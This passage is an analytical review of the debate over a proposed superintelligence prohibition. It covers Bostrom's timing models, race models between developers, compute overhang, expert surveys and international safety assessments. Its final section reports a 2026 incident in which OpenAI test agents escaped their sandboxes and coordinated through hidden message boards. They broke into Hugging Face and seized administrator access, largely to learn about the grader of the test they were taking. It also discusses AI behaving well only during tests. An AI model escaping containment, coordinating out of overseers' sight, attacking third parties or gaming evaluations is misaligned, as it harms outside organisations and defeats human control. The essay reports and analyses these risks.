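By this measure, waiting until the risk falls to 1% is worse than launching immediately at 50%. The model conflicts with the safety condition even more when research makes little progress. If risk falls by only 1% a year, launching at once at 50% risk is the best choice in Bostrom's model, because waiting would reduce the risk so little. Under the 2025 statement, the same lack of progress would be a reason to keep the prohibition.

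One of the model's assumptions makes short delays look more harmful than they are. An average of 40 remaining years gives an annual death rate of 2.5%, but the current rate is only about 0.8% (170,000 deaths a day among eight billion people), because most people alive today are fairly young and won't die for decades. Putting 0.8% into the same formula lowers the launch point to just under 7%, which takes about 20 years to reach. The death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged, so the best wait on Bostrom's other assumptions is probably between nine and 20 years.

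### Discounting, better lives and a late pause

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. With 50% initial risk and 10% progress, a discount rate of 3%, which means caring 3% less about each successive year, lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait falls to 6.7 years, or to 4.1 years if it is ten times as good. In the twice-as-good case, allowing for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives raises the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

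Those changes are modest, but discounting has a much larger effect on the launch-or-never result. With a 3% discount rate and no safety progress, the highest acceptable risk drops from 97% to about 44%. With the same discount rate and 10% safety progress, even an infinitely good life after the launch would justify launching immediately only if the risk were below about 34%. Above that, waiting still improves people's chances of reaching that life.

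A more elaborate version separates the years before anyone can build the system from a deliberate pause afterwards. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it under constraints and use it to help them. In his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for another year, then 5% or 10%, and eventually 2%. The best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years. If the decision-maker can also speed up the earlier stage, doing so is better in many of the scenarios.

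This is nearly the opposite of the 2025 statement, which would stop developers before they had the system that Bostrom wants researchers to study. Bostrom's model also puts numbers on Dean Ball's objection that nobody can learn whether a superintelligence is safe without building much of it. But the numbers are Bostrom's guesses, so they can't settle the disagreement. The model also assumes that catastrophe can happen only at launch. If a superintelligence might escape or manipulate the people testing it, the months that Bostrom treats as the most productive could also be the most dangerous.

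Bostrom's last version adds safety tests. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk, and the decision-maker updates after every result. The best plan is then to launch early if the tests go well and wait longer if they go badly. In one scenario, testing lengthened the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. This supports tying the end of the prohibition to evidence rather than a date, as the 2025 statement does, but it doesn't support the statement's standard of evidence, since few scientists would call an 11.5% chance of extinction safe.

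### Ways a pause could go wrong

Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because nobody controls the timing of superintelligence. He lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. Development might move to less scrupulous developers or into military programmes exempt from the rules. Enforcing a global ban might require so much surveillance and control that the world became more totalitarian.

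He also worries that a temporary ban would become permanent. The people who influence the decision will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they may prefer to wait a few decades. A new generation in the same position may then prefer to wait a few more. A prohibition with no end date, like the one in the 2025 statement, seems especially likely to become permanent in this way.

Of the pauses he considers, Bostrom is relatively favorable to a voluntary one, in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, but he thinks the lead is only a few months. He says that a law allowing superintelligence once it met safety standards might in theory be better than an outright ban. Such a law is close to the safety condition, but he raises the familiar objection that the criteria would be hard to specify. He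 gives no probability for any of the 14 dangers, so his list is more useful as warnings for whoever drafts a moratorium than as a case against one.

### What the timing models leave out

Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist and leaves the interests of future generations for later work, a choice that largely determines the answer. For someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives, ordinary deaths during the wait matter much less. The main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, wipes out humanity first. If that chance is h a year, then by the same reasoning, the best time to launch is when P = h/(h + r). With r = 10% and h = 0.1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the launch point is about 1%, which takes about 39 years to reach from 50%. On these numbers, the standard that looked far too strict when counting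 only people alive today is about right.

The short waits in Bostrom's tables depend on people putting almost no weight on anyone born later. The reader who found the misprint also asked what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With 20% initial risk and 10% progress, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. By Bostrom's formula, the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%, and those people would still expect to live about 1,000 years.

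Bostrom accepts much of this. Replying to comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people as his overall view, but that it might be part of a more plausible one. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician who credits Bostrom as a major influence, called this kind of disclaimer a way to escape responsibility for a reckless conclusion. He was dismayed that Bostrom had published this analysis first and postponed the one that includes future people. He also worries about how policymakers will read the paper, which is reasonable but isn't an objection to the mathematics.

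The average also hides a conflict between age groups. Under the formula above, someone with ten years to live should accept an almost immediate launch at 50% risk. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has nothing to lose by waiting, because Bostrom set m1 equal to that person's current death rate. The gains from hurrying therefore go mostly to the old and ill, while the young bear much of the risk. Bostrom recognises the conflict and argues that policymakers who give priority to the worst off should launch sooner, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait. That argument requires the poor to receive the treatments. His models assume everyone does, which is far from certain if a few companies or governments own the superintelligence.

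People may also value things other than a long and pleasant life. One commenter listed wanting one's children to be happy, wanting the world not to end and wanting to live in a world one understands. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours hurrying, so the two may roughly cancel out. This answer applies to family members who are already alive, but not to the wish that humanity should continue, which he again left for the analysis he had postponed. Another commenter pointed out that death isn't the worst possible outcome, since a superintelligence that obeyed a few powerful people might let them enslave everyone else.

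Several readers thought Bostrom had neglected other ways to save lives, such as ordinary research on ageing. He agreed that progress on these would justify a longer wait. In one of his scenarios, superintelligence is already possible, deaths before the launch fall to the level expected after it, and people discount the future only slightly. The best pause then lasts about 15 years if the risk is 50% and 43 years if it is 99%. A government that prohibited superintelligence would therefore have a strong reason to spend more on medicine.

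Haggstrom's most important complaint, as far as the requirement of public approval is concerned, is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Haggstrom doesn't insist on everyone's consent, but thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom told a critic, correctly, that people can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. But this means that even a perfect model of timing can't replace the public's permission or show whether it is needed.

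### A race between developers

Bostrom's timing models have one decision-maker, but in reality several developers are competing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that competition. There are n teams, each with a capability c drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

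A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If every team has chosen the same safety level s and one lowers its own by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × se/μ. However, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now faces an extra risk ε of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The teams stop lowering their safety levels when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

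Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
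| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Nobody has measured μ or e for real AI companies, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The useful result is the direction in which each factor moves the risk. In the model, reducing enmity always makes the race safer, and reducing the number of teams usually does. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close can't be as cautious without risking its lead.

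The teams would all be better off if they could bind themselves to be careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff in this model. With two teams, full enmity and no information, each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions. But if one team takes full precautions, the other gains by taking slightly fewer. An enforceable agreement could remove that incentive.

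### A moratorium that binds only some

A moratorium that bound only some developers could make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on which ones it bound. In the model, when enmity is 1 and nobody knows any team's capability, cutting the number of teams from five to two lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 50%. A single remaining team would have no one to race and so no reason to skimp on safety.

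It matters more who drops out when the teams know one another's capabilities. The leader's safety level is then its lead over the second team divided by e. Take three teams with capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and an enmity of 1. The leader is 0.3 ahead, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If a moratorium binds only the leader, the second team takes over with a lead of 0.1 and the chance rises to 90%. If it binds only the second team, the leader is 0.4 ahead and the chance falls to 60%. A country that has the leading developers and stops them alone could therefore make a disaster more likely, at least if its rivals were close behind one another. (A later section deals with how close China actually is to the United States.)

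The model probably understates this danger because all its teams have the same attitude to risk, whereas the developers that ignore a moratorium are likely to be the ones that worry least about safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes were far from the frontier, so a moratorium could work for a while without covering every programme, but it would have to cover more of them as computing power became cheaper.

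### Is racing in anyone's interest?

Later papers disagree about whether states would want a moratorium even if others could join. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is the most pessimistic. It argues that because a catastrophe would hurt the winner and the loser equally, it doesn't affect how each side compares coming first with coming second, so both race however terrible the catastrophe would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) starts from a similar prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but argues that this doesn't describe the real situation. It contends that racing raises the risks, may bring smaller benefits than it seems to, and makes opponents more likely to race too. Roussel and Lauwaert (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also use a game model to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could serve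 a country's own interests.

Much of this disagreement comes down to how bad it is to come second. Suppose that winning is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. The chance of catastrophe is 50% if both countries race, 30% if one does, and zero if neither does, in which case each is equally likely to come first later. These numbers are invented, but they show how the best choice changes with the value of second place:

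| Value of coming second | If the rival races | If the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Race (0.25 against 0) | Race (0.70 against 0.50) |
| 0.5 | Race (0.375 against 0.35) | Hold back (0.75 against 0.70) |
| 0.6 | Hold back (0.42 against 0.40) | Hold back (0.80 against 0.70) |

In the top row, where losing is as bad as dying, each country races whatever the other does, so an agreement would need penalties to survive. A government that describes second place as the end of its civilisation is in effect persuading itself that it is in this row. In the bottom row, neither country wants to race at all. The middle row may be the most hopeful realistic case, because each country would hold back if it were confident that the other was doing the same. Verification could provide that confidence without heavy penalties.

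Several models from 2026 let the risk and the pace of development change over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to approach a safety threshold that rises over time. The firms can go on racing forever when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance makes a race safer, but the two results concern different situations. Knowing a rival's position can tempt a racing team to skimp on safety, whereas parties to an agreement need that knowledge to tell whether anyone is cheating. In another model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed, which agrees with the older result that more teams usually mean more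 danger.

### Hardware that accumulates during a pause

If developers stop training larger models but manufacturers keep making better chips, computing power that nobody has used for training builds up, which critics call an overhang. If the computing power available to a developer doubled every year, the first training run after a five-year pause could be 32 times as large as the last one before it. Better algorithms would add to the jump. Bostrom fears that AI would then advance explosively, with more risk than if it had improved steadily, and that society would have missed the chance to adapt to weaker systems first. In the extreme case, a pause would last until people could run dangerous AI on ordinary consumer hardware, where no government could control it.

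The argument also applies to cheating while the pause is still in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement between a leading developer and a follower while computing power keeps growing. The follower would need 12 months to catch up when the pause starts, but less than six after 24 months of full compliance. For a proposed 36-month pause, the model supports holding a review no later than about month 19, or between months 25 and 26 if the parties also do matching safety research. These dates depend on the model's chosen payoffs and monitoring costs, although doubling the assumed length of AI's takeoff barely changed the month-19 date. This is a problem for a prohibition with no end date, because an agreement that every party wants to keep at the start might be worth breaking two years later.

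One reply is that a moratorium could also limit hardware. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban on advanced AI that includes its computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. This would keep the overhang small, but the ban would be much broader than the one proposed in the 2025 statement and harder to enforce. A pause might also slow chip production without any legal limit on chips, since companies buy so many AI chips because they expect to train and sell better models. In the post discussed in the previous section, wolajacy made a similar point about investment, but as an argument against pausing. Chip production would slow less if only superintelligence were prohibited, because companies would still need chips to run and improve legal AI.

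Governments could also lift a moratorium gradually. They might raise a compute threshold by a fixed amount each year and require tests at every step, so that nobody could use all the accumulated hardware at once. This would work only if the authority enforcing the moratorium kept its power after the ban ended. The 2025 statement specifies when the prohibition may end but not how, and a sudden end would be the worst choice if overhang is a danger.

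A pause can still be better than no pause even if capability jumps when it ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that a lab that waits has more computing power when it resumes, so a pause changes the path of development as well as delaying it. But the lab may also know more about safety, especially if it spent the pause on that research. Which effect is larger depends on how long the pause lasts, how fast research reduces risk, and how much the extra computing power, or overhang, raises it. If safety research reduces risk at a continuous rate of 10% a year and the overhang doubles the risk on resumption, the pause must last about seven years to break even. Starting from a 50% risk, a five-year pause would end at about 61% and a ten-year pause at about 37%. If the overhang kept growing, however, even a longer pause might never break even. The overhang argument is therefore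 strongest against a short pause that doesn't restrict hardware and gives safety researchers little time or money.

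## What experts and scientific panels say about safety

Bostrom had to assume a risk of catastrophe in his models, and he tried several figures. AI researchers are the obvious people to ask for a better one. Their answers make it fairly clear that the safety condition has not been met, but they are poor estimates of the size of the risk.

### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the most quoted survey, which dates from 2023 and collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the Berkeley research group that runs the survey, the team wrote to about 20,000 authors, everyone it could contact from six venues, and 15% took part. Of those who answered, 38% put at least a 10% chance on a long-run outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g.,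 human extinction)". The team told them to assume that someone would build machines able to outperform humans at every task, so the answers don't reflect doubts about whether that will happen.

Nearly all respondents also answered one of three more direct questions about extinction, which the team assigned at random.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|
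| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | About half | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | About a quarter | 10% |
| AI advances causing the same within 100 years | About a quarter | 5% |
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming machines outperform humans at every task | Nearly everyone | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second answer shouldn't be higher than the first. It was twice as high, which suggests that many researchers have no settled estimate and produce a number when asked. The mean answer to the first question was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. The results also depend greatly on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question to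 people who had chosen to attend a talk at Harvard, and their median answer was about 50%.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions reflected the views of people who already feared extinction. If many sceptics also declined, the results would exaggerate the field's concern. AI Impacts replies that the invitation didn't mention risk and that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that worried specialists didn't produce the result, but it also means that much of the sample had barely considered the subject, which makes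 their estimates less useful as expert judgement.

Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a larger survey, in which a University College London team asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them and found little concern about extinction. The response rate was only 4%. The result is also compatible with that of the smaller survey, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation or unemployment when asked an open question about their worries.

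AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. The 2023 answers still seem to be the standard reference, since *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) used them as the benchmark for the answers 241 language models gave to the extinction question. The models' answers aren't a substitute for a new survey, because the models learned from text in which people argue about these numbers.

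*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the newest large consultation of experts, which asked about nearer and smaller disasters. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after learning what the others thought. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. With practical precautions, the number fell to five. However, a catastrophe could mean a loss of over $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause, so the study is weak evidence about extinction. It is better evidence that experts expect ordinary precautions to help a lot but not enough.

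None of these surveys asked whether developers could build superintelligence safely, but the 2023 answers allow a rough check. Suppose "safely" meant a risk below 10%, which would be a very lenient limit for any other technology. On the question behind the 38% figure, 62% of respondents thought the risk was that low. On the question about losing control, at most half did. With a limit of 5%, at most half would have agreed on any of the four questions. These results are some way from broad consensus, even though both limits are looser than the nuclear industry's standards.

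The surveys don't show a consensus that superintelligence would be disastrous either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) refers to a broad consensus that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe, and cites the 38% figure among its evidence, but 38% is a minority. The statement's supporters don't need to show such a consensus, because the safety condition keeps the prohibition in place while scientists disagree.

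Researchers' forecasts about AI in general are also open to doubt. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2025, another group of experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put it at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. OpenAI's agents solved one the following year, as Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026). People who disagreed this much about a well-defined event in their own field are unlikely to know the chance of extinction precisely.

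### The sceptics' reasons

Well-known researchers disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the chance of doom that range from 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to less than 0.01% (Yann LeCun), with Bengio at 20%. Some estimates refer to extinction and others to permanent disempowerment, but differences in definition could not explain a gap this large. The gap also isn't between experts and outsiders, since LeCun shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton.

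LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made one of the main sceptical arguments in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argue that humans want to survive and dominate because natural selection gave them those drives, and that AI systems didn't evolve this way, so they could be extremely intelligent without wanting power. LeCun also expects engineers to build objectives and guardrails into advanced AI and to improve them gradually, as they did with aircraft.

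The argument from evolution is a good reason not to assume that intelligence brings ambition, but training can also produce goals that nobody intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The game is very different from a machine seizing power, but it shows that developers can reward the behaviour they want and still get a different goal. It doesn't show whether such mistakes would lead a superintelligence to resist correction. LeCun is confident that engineers would fix them in time, but his prediction depends on methods that don't exist yet.

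Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that experts are mistaking bad corporate conduct for a new property of machines. In their view, the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026 did what anyone should expect of software with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules. They also warn against treating a model's written reasoning, which they regard as only plausible text, as a record of its intentions. They would rather hold companies liable than rely on a contested story about catastrophe.

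They may well be right about who was to blame, but their account doesn't support the claim that superintelligence would be safe. If leading companies can't be trusted to secure today's agents, that is a reason to doubt that superintelligence "will be done safely", whatever the agents' goals are.

Bengio and colleagues divide the sceptics into those who think AI will never have the abilities needed to escape control and those who think monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour. The first group may give extinction a tiny probability without having any view on whether people could control a superintelligence. Only the second group is saying that a superintelligence would be safe, so a low estimate of extinction risk shouldn't automatically count as support for lifting the ban.

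### Two international assessments

Governments have set up two scientific bodies that are closer than any survey to what the safety condition seems to require. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, came out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Its 2026 edition, published in February, calls alignment "an open scientific problem". It finds early signs of the abilities an AI would need to escape control, but concludes that current systems don't pose an immediate risk of escaping it. It also finds too little evidence to tell whether today's behaviour would develop into a loss of control in more capable systems.

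Over 100 experts contributed to the report, but they didn't vote on it. A team of about 30 wrote the text, and reviewers commented on drafts. The reviewers included an advisory panel, with members nominated by more than 30 countries and organisations, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers used the comments where they thought it appropriate, and Bengio had ultimate responsibility.

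The contributors included people on opposite sides of the debate. Hinton and Russell, who signed the 2025 statement, were senior advisers, but so were Dietterich and Arvind Narayanan. Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, who wrote with Narayanan in favour of resilience, belonged to the writing group. This probably explains why the key passage reports only that some experts find extinction plausible and others do not. A reader can't tell from it how many contributors hold each view.

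The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. The Panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026), published in July, found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking. It said that keeping agents controllable as they become more capable is an unsolved problem, and found "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions. The Panel's 40 members come from all regions and serve as individuals, not as representatives of governments or employers. The report expresses their "broad consensus", but no member has to endorse every point.

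The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI went somewhat further in September, in a brief about the incident at OpenAI. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it warned that stopping those agents did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents even today. But the brief doesn't predict a severe loss of control. The Panel's web page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* adds that the brief estimates neither the probability nor the timing of one. Tucker and colleagues quote its explanation that "no reliable estimate" exists.

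These findings are more relevant to the safety condition than the survey numbers. Two broad groups, one of which included prominent sceptics, concluded that nobody has a reliable method for controlling highly autonomous AI. Someone can accept that and still think extinction very unlikely. The closest thing to a scientific consensus is therefore that the problem remains unsolved, so a government that adopted the 2025 statement would have no basis for lifting the prohibition now.

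The two assessments aren't fully independent. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and he signed the 2025 statement. At least two other members of the UN Panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, advised on the International AI Safety Report, which the Panel cites. The UN's rules exclude military AI from the Panel's work, so it couldn't certify that a military superintelligence was safe.

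Assessments like these also go out of date quickly. In February Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, but couldn't work alone for long enough to escape control. METR (November 2026), in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to ...", found that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. Half the time is a looser standard than "reliably", but the change is still large for nine months. A finding of safety would need an expiry date, or at least a list of the systems it covered.

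### How a field can establish that it agrees

Climate science has the best-known procedure for stating how confident experts are in a finding. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. It combines the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. If it can also estimate a probability, it uses fixed terms, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. Outside experts and governments comment on drafts, and governments then approve the summary line by line.

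The IPCC's reports show how a scientific consensus on climate change formed. In 1995 the IPCC wrote that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. In 2001 it judged that humans had "likely" caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013, and in 2021 it called human influence on warming unequivocal. This took 26 years, even though scientists could measure the warming as it happened.

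The passages on control in the two AI assessments have no such grades. If they did, the claim that existing methods could keep a superintelligence under human control would presumably get limited evidence and low agreement, the lowest rating. Such grades would be more informative than "experts disagree", and later editions could show whether anything had changed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) shows that researchers can agree on a long document about AI safety, but the document covers which problems to study, including how to assess the risk of losing control.

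Any procedure for deciding whether the safety condition has been met would have to start with a precise question. A legislature could set the acceptable risk, which isn't a scientific matter, and experts could then estimate whether a particular developer's plan stayed within it. For example, they might judge whether a specific system and its controls had less than a one in 10,000 chance of permanently escaping human control.

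Choosing the experts is harder. The researchers surveyed in 2023 know how to build AI, but only about 10% had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Specialists in AI safety know more about the question, but many chose the field because they were already worried. One solution is Roger Cooke's method of combining expert opinions, which engineers have used to assess the risk of rare accidents. It gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers. In AI, the test questions could be forecasts of what the next models will be able to do, although experts who forecast this well could still be wrong about superintelligence.

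The threshold also determines who can block a decision. With a threshold of two thirds, supporters could override up to a third of the experts. If 90% had to agree, slightly more than a tenth could keep the ban in place forever, even if some of them would oppose superintelligence however safe it was. A government could reduce this problem by requiring dissenters to publish the specific flaw they see in the plan, so that others could check it.

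For decades the US National Institutes of Health held consensus conferences at which specialists presented evidence to a panel with no financial or career stake in the answer, and the panel wrote the conclusion. A panel on superintelligence could work the same way. Employees of AI companies could testify about their systems, as could the companies' most committed critics, but neither group would decide. Finding enough qualified panelists without a stake would be difficult.

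### How well experts judge safety research

Even impartial experts might not be very good at judging safety. "TASTE" (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models could pick the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already labelled. It estimated that a human expert would match those labels 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two experts who each matched the labels at that rate and made mistakes independently would agree with each other on about 65% of pairs (0.77² + 0.23²).

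A panel could do better than its members. Under the same assumption, a majority of nine such experts would match the labels about 97% of the time. But experts who trained in the same places and read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, which voting can't correct. The labels are also expert opinions, so a panel that matches them could still be wrong. Choosing the better of two proposals is also probably easier than certifying a plan, because the better proposal might still be useless.

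AI can't yet fill the gap, since the best model in the study matched the labels 60% of the time. Sarah Wang repeated the test in "GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE..." (November 2026) and found that two newer models scored near chance and a third below it.

### Agreeing about a system nobody has built

Scientists can sometimes assess whether a technology is safe before it is used. Some critics think a consensus on superintelligence is impossible in principle because scientists can't study a system that doesn't exist, but this is wrong as a general claim about technology. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, some people feared that it might create black holes or other objects that could destroy the Earth. Physicists at CERN, the laboratory that built it, responded in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). They pointed out that cosmic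 rays had already caused collisions at least as energetic without destroying the planet. On Earth alone, these collisions were equivalent to running the collider's whole programme about 100,000 times. Other physicists could check that argument before the machine was switched on.

An argument can also look sound and be wrong. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg drew the general lesson in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which is that an estimate of risk has to include the chance that the argument behind it is flawed:

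P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety argument puts the risk from a superintelligence at one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed. If the risk in that case is 5%, the median from the 2023 survey, the total risk is about 0.25%, or one in 400. That is about 2,500 times the original estimate. Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so more calculations within the same argument would hardly reduce it. Independent arguments would reduce it much more.

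In AI, developers call such an argument a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bengio and colleagues mention safety cases as one way to show that a model is unlikely to defeat its controls. They also list three things that must come together for a loss of control:

- the AI is capable of undermining human control,
- it has a tendency to use that capability,
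- people deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

A safety case has to show that an AI system lacks the capability to cause harm, lacks harmful tendencies, or is contained by its surroundings. Lack of capability has been the easiest to argue for today's models, because evaluators can test for it. This argument isn't available for a superintelligence, which by definition would also be better than people at deceiving and planning. Developers would have to show either that it had no harmful tendencies, which depends on solving alignment, or that its surroundings would contain it even though it was more intelligent than the people who designed them. Reviewers could examine either argument in advance, but at the moment they would have little to examine, because neither rests on a theory that anyone has tested nearly as well as particle physics.

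Scientists could in principle agree that a superintelligence is safe before it is built, but probably not if developers went straight to it from today's models. More realistically, developers would predict, before training each new system, how it would behave and which controls would hold, and independent scientists would check the predictions afterwards. A long run of correct predictions would justify more confidence in the next one. But the final step would still be to a system that might recognise the tests and behave well only during them.

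## What tests and incidents show about control

Developers already make predictions of this kind about their current systems, and in July 2026 one of OpenAI's predictions proved badly wrong. The company was testing how well several of its models could break into software, and it expected the test environments to keep them off the internet. The models escaped those environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

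### The Hugging Face incident

The trouble began two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In May the company was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. It ran them as agents, which use software tools to work through a task on their own, and meant to keep most of them apart. On 12 May one agent left a note for others on a shared internal service, and on 26 May another reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. But when the agents crashed the service on 4 July, the people who responded didn't know that agents had used it as a message board, or why that mattered. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and resumed the tests.

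By 8 July the agents had a new board. Over the next few days they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took some private data and obtained credentials for its systems. They then returned to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it with its agents until 20 July, a day after a security alert.

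About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had assumed beforehand that only a few agents were involved (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026).

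The known damage was small for an attack of that size. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, and Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had copied whole databases or tampered with the software it distributes. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk copying in the logs doesn't prove that no data was taken.

The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already found the required answers by cheating, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the automated grader would also check how they got them. Cotra concluded that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the grader. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how agents got their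 answers, so the attack did not raise their scores.

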